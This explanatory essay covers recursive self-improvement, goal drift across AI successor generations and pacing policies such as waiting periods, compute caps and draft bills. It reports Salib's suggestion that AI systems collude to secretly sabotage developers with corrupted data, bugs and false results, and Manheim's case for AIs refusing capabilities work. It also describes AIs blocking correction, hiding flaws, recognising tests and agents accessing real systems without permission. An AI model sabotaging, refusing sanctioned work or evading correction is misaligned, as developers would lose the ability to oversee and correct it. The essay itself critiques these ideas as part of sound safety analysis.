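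The trait faded instead of growing, which is mildly reassuring. Vo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roe and colleagues in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated training. In the rare runs where a trait strengthened, the model's writing got worse. But both experiments restarted from the original model each time, so errors could not build up in the weights as they might if a company kept modifying one system. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's answers passed the filter.

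### Fifty generations

A small chance of losing the intended goals in each generation can add up. If each generation keeps them with probability 0.99, the probability that they survive fifty generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

| Chance that one generation keeps the goals | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

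Fifty generations take 25 years if each lasts six months, but less than a year if each lasts a week. A faster loop therefore needs much greater reliability per generation to be equally safe over the same period.

The calculation assumes that every generation has the same, independent risk of losing the goals, and that lost goals never come back. But the 1 per cent may instead reflect doubt about whether the developers' method works at all. If the method either succeeds every time or fails every time, the probability that all fifty generations keep the goals is 0.99. The risk may also change from one generation to the next. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, 21.1 per cent of the tenth generation's answers mentioned owls. If the students had kept losing the trait at the rate of the first step, only about 0.3 per cent would have.

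Nobody has measured the probability that goals survive a real chain of successors, and smaller experiments disagree. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that initially aligned agents, adapting their strategies through experience, quickly drifted towards misbehaviour when it was rewarded. *SAHOO* (2026) monitored models for drift while they improved themselves. The models got 3.8 to 18.3 per cent better at their tasks, and drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below a danger level of 0.44. This suggests monitoring can help, but the study devised its own measure of drift and compares its method with unmonitored improvement only implicitly.

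### Systems that want correction

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano gave a reason to expect errors to shrink. He argued that an AI that wants people to stay informed, remain in control and correct its mistakes would not need exactly the right values. If it noticed a flaw in itself, including in its willingness to accept correction, it would tell people and help fix it. Christiano compared this to a broad basin of attraction, in which a system that starts near enough to the right place moves closer over time. Omohundro's argument would then work in people's favour, because the goal the AI preserved would include being open to correction.

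Repair can greatly reduce goal drift. Suppose each generation still has a 1 per cent chance of losing the intended goals, but every flawed generation has a 20 per cent chance of producing a repaired successor. After fifty generations, the probability of having the intended goals is about 95 per cent, compared with 61 per cent without repair, and it stays at about that level.

This result depends on the flawed systems allowing the repair. If one failure in ten produces an AI that blocks all later correction, the figure falls to about 91 per cent after 50 generations and 59 per cent after 500. An AI might block correction deliberately. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI corrupt every AI after it, and Chan and colleagues similarly warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

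The first system must also start inside the basin. An AI that wants its developers' approval can look much like one that wants correction, but it has a reason to hide its flaws. Someone must also notice the errors, and Vo and colleagues' tenth generation shows how a test can miss a trait when it uses the wrong instructions. People must still understand the system well enough to recognise a good repair, and have time to make one.

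*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that no generation of AI would have to align something vastly more intelligent than itself, because each would build only a slightly more capable successor. Each generation might also have new tools for reading an AI's internal workings, which AI might find easier to interpret than people do. Smaller improvements should make failure less likely at each step, but they also require more steps. The AI must also want to make the right repairs. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that an AI may prefer to change itself in ways people would not like, just as a serial killer who becomes more intelligent need not become kinder.

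### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

If AI systems can't reliably pass on their goals to their successors, a capable system might notice this. Salib argues that a more capable successor would threaten an AI for the same reasons it would threaten people, since it might pursue different goals and have the power to achieve them. The AI would therefore have reason to delay building a successor until it could align the successor with itself.

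An AI's behaviour would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved system.

| Order of abilities | What the AI would do | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improve itself, then stop until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improve itself without pausing | High |
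| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Wait until it solves alignment | Low |
| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Wait until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment before both of the others, in either order | Improve itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because ordinary people can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that AI progress will stall near human level if AI systems have any say, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first. He argues that the dangerous-looking rows, in which alignment comes early, are likely only if alignment is easy, in which case people should soon solve it too.

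One objection is that some improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals. It could run on faster chips, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib replies that a copy whose goal refers to itself, such as maximising the metal it personally bends, would become a competitor, and that thinking at a very different speed could change an AI's goals. These replies show that the risk is not zero, but not that an AI would refuse a large gain to avoid it.

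Some AIs would also be less cautious about self-modification than others. A simple goal might be easier to pass on to a successor than concern for everything people value, so an AI with a simple goal, which would be more dangerous, could be the first to go ahead. Competition weakens caution further, because an AI that expects a rival or its own developers to replace it may prefer a successor that shares most of its goals to one that shares none.

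Salib's argument does not cover systems that improve AI without considering their own goals, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. He acknowledges that people could use such tools to improve AI and calls this a serious danger, but he does not count it as self-improvement. Yet so far AI has helped improve AI mostly under human direction, and current models show little sign of the reluctance he predicts. He noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, so to be reluctant, an AI evidently needs goals of its own that it would act to protect, as well as an understanding of the argument.

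Reluctance could be dangerous too. Salib suggests that AI systems might cooperate to stop people from improving AI by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. He presents this as a way AI might save people from themselves, but an AI that secretly sabotages its developers' work has already escaped their control. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, argues for refusal, in case AI systems listen to reason when people do not. If an AI refused openly, its developers would know, and could retrain it or give the work to a model that did not refuse.

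## Oversight, social adaptation and limits on the pace

Faster AI research could leave too few people able to recognise flaws in AI systems and too little time to repair them. Chan and colleagues calculate that if progress became ten times as fast, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They warn that people could then lose oversight of the research, that threats could arrive before the defences against them, and that whoever was ahead could escape the usual checks on power.

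### Losing sight of the research

Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and its safety team spends the whole three months testing it. At ten times the pace, the team would have nine days. It could run fewer tests, or it could have AI run them and read only the summaries. Either way, people would see less of the work. Researchers who stopped writing training code and reading experiment logs would also get out of practice, and after a few generations of models they might not recognise a fault, which later models could then inherit.

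The first step has already happened at the leading companies, where AI writes most of the code. Chan and colleagues report that recent models have become harder to oversee and that nobody can yet rely on AI to oversee other AI, but they don't measure lost skill. Both Chan and colleagues and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describe how, in 2026, agents from more than one company went beyond their test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission.

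AI can also speed up safety work, as it did when Anthropic's agents reduced known faults in small models. People could check that work because they already knew what the faults were, but they can't do the same for a fault nobody has thought of. If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research by the same factor, their results will arrive in the same order as before, with less time in between. Safety research will gain on capabilities research only if AI helps it more, and at present AI helps most with work that is quick to score, such as making training more efficient.

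### How well outsiders can judge the risk

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models the company had in July was low. It argued that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that if misalignment appears only in certain situations, safeguards will probably limit the harm. Anthropic listed ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

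In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and that Anthropic's methods might have missed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

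If the July models were safe because there was a limit to what they could do, each more capable model needs a new safety argument, so this reassurance doesn't last long. At the doubling time METR reported in November, the length of the tasks that models can complete is now about two and a half times what it was in mid-July.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Outsiders have since had better access. For its November review of the risks from automated research, METR saw extensive unpublished data and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. Better access lets evaluators check a company's claims, but they still have no reliable way to show that a capable model is aligned.

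### Threats that outrun defences

Some defences depend on factories, deliveries and public cooperation, which AI can speed up much less than it can speed up design. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design either, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person.

Suppose attackers need ten years to design a dangerous virus, while defenders need two years to design a vaccine and one more to make and distribute it. If both start today, the vaccine is ready seven years before the virus. If AI makes design work ten times as fast but making and distributing the vaccine still takes a year, the virus takes one year and the vaccine takes 1.2 years, so the defenders finish about ten weeks too late.

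Computer security is more balanced, because attack and defence are both mostly digital. Even there, an organisation may take weeks to install a fix that AI wrote in minutes. The order in which abilities arrive could also cause trouble in any field. For example, a model that can help make biological weapons might appear before its developers have good safeguards against misuse.

Physical limits also slow attackers, many of whom would need laboratories and materials as well as a design. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation remain as slow as they are now. AI could also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. The imbalance between attackers and defenders is worst for threats that spread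 by themselves and are cheap to make.

Governments can make the slow preparations for an intelligence explosion in advance. Chan and colleagues want them to fund medical countermeasures and draw up emergency plans for a loss of control over AI, an international crisis or a severe shock to employment. They also want officials to learn to use AI safely in their own work, so that governments can react faster. Laws, institutions and stockpiles can take years to build, so if governments waited for clear signs of an intelligence explosion before starting, most of these defences would be ready only after it had happened.

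### A small lead at high speed

No AI developer currently has a long lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones.

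A lead of a few months would matter much more if progress were faster. If the leader's research became ten times as fast, and a rival still took four months to match any given model, the rival would be behind by as much progress as now takes 40 months. A state might turn such a lead into a decisive military advantage, for instance in cyberspace. A company might keep its best models secret and use them to win over key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated much of its work would depend on fewer people, so fewer people could block a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate. Rivals who expected this might attack first.

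The 40-month figure holds only if rivals get no faster at catching up. They would have their own AI researchers, and they might copy or steal the leader's methods. If catching up also became ten times as fast, the four-month gap would shrink to about 12 days and the leader's advantage would be no greater than it is today. But rivals now learn a lot from the models that leaders release, so a company that kept its best models for internal research would be harder to follow. Downloadable models help AI spread rapidly, which limits one company's power but also puts dangerous abilities in more hands.

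### Reporting and thresholds

An intelligence explosion could begin inside a company without outsiders noticing. According to Chan and colleagues, the reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they decide to use research agents more widely, which important decisions the agents influence, and what goes wrong. They also suggest placing auditors or supervisors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

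Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a disclosure that would be easier to check. Each company would report the share of its computing power that goes to each activity, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The company in their example uses 64 per cent for research on capabilities, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. Outsiders could take a rise in the capabilities share as a warning that the company was putting more into the self-improvement loop, though they could not tell from it how much progress the computing produced.

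Reporting on automation is still largely voluntary, but outside scrutiny is increasing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

Thresholds are meant to help people act on such information by requiring extra safeguards once AI can do a certain amount of the research. A usable threshold is hard to define. Even METR, which had extensive access, could say only that the July models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also revised that threshold since its previous risk report.

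A company can weaken its own commitments as well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had dropped a promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A month later Anthropic still delayed a model unilaterally, but if it had decided not to, nobody could have held it to the promise.

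### Waiting between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build successor after successor without human intervention or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a regulator could extend the wait. The government could also block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

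A fixed wait between generations would rule out singular growth, but the loop could still go very fast. A wait would also only give people time to examine each new model, whereas an approval requirement would make someone decide whether to proceed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could have independent bodies evaluate models before companies use them internally. If those evaluators could not tell an aligned model from one that merely behaves well in tests, their approval would be weak evidence that a model is aligned.

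The delay to AI progress can be much shorter than the wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the company loses ten days. Over a dozen generations, the losses would add up to four months.

Researchers have estimated the effect of several such measures:

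| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
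| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the last row comes from Larsen and Dean. The other rows come from the AI Futures Project. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls the project's figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock used the project's takeoff model, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate on its blog, so the figures do not independently confirm one another.

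Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds it absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the 60-day version falls well short of that. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice for longer ones.

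The first row of the table is Anthropic's other measure. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in such a close race, while the AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, because research continues during the delay and the training run can start from better methods in January, but a competitor might still release a better model first. Lifland thinks the project's estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

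The six-week delay may matter more than its length suggests, depending on how Anthropic uses the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment projects. If they stay there, this change could outlast the delay.

### From a statement to a speed limit

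In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

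Amodei went further in September and called on the industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had already objected. The agreement was only in principle and did not settle what the companies would limit or who would check.

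Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since suggested limiting perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that score better than a set level until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki notes that scores are hard to compare between companies and that the limit would miss improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game the limit. They point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and such a model would predict ordinary text badly.

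A cap on computing for capabilities research is harder to evade in this way, because it limits the research's inputs instead of trying to measure its outputs. But a cap of fifteen per cent allows more computing as the total stock of chips grows, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Larsen and Dean think even a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put a more lasting policy in place.

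Congress is considering limits as well. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced the outline of a bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It is one of three serious proposals, none of which is law:

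| Proposal | Main approach | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |

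The pace clause bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not stop the company from using that model internally to build the next one. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in January 2027 and that period ran from enactment, they would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then, in 2027.

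The companies' support for regulation has also been uneven. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei has since said a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

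### The case for a pause, and against limits

Some people think slowing down is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China refused and raced ahead, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. The proposal to enhance humans first would also require a long pause.

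Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and some people may die waiting for them if limits delay it. How much people lose depends on the kind of limit, though. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving computing away from capabilities research raises customers' share from 19 to 51 per cent, so people would get more use out of existing models while waiting longer for better ones. A delay would also only postpone most benefits, whereas a permanent loss of control might end them altogether. How much delay is worth accepting therefore depends on how much it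 reduces that risk, which METR's review suggests nobody can yet measure well.

Rivals who keep going are a harder problem. If Amodei is right that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of China, the extra year or two he hopes for would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. China might slow down somewhat. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models and could steal American algorithms, so a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips, but neither these controls nor having less to copy would stop China's own research. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, and concludes that the United States cannot achieve this without an international agreement.

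Such an agreement would need inspectors who could verify compliance. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing, and a company might describe work on capabilities as safety research. Improvements that need little computing would be even harder to detect. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools now, along with ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre.

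The power to enforce a limit can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow down every company except one it favoured, which would create the concentration of power that limits are supposed to prevent. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement but commented that pacing would work only if it were international and could make things worse if done badly. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the two countries have not agreed on any limit to the pace of AI research.
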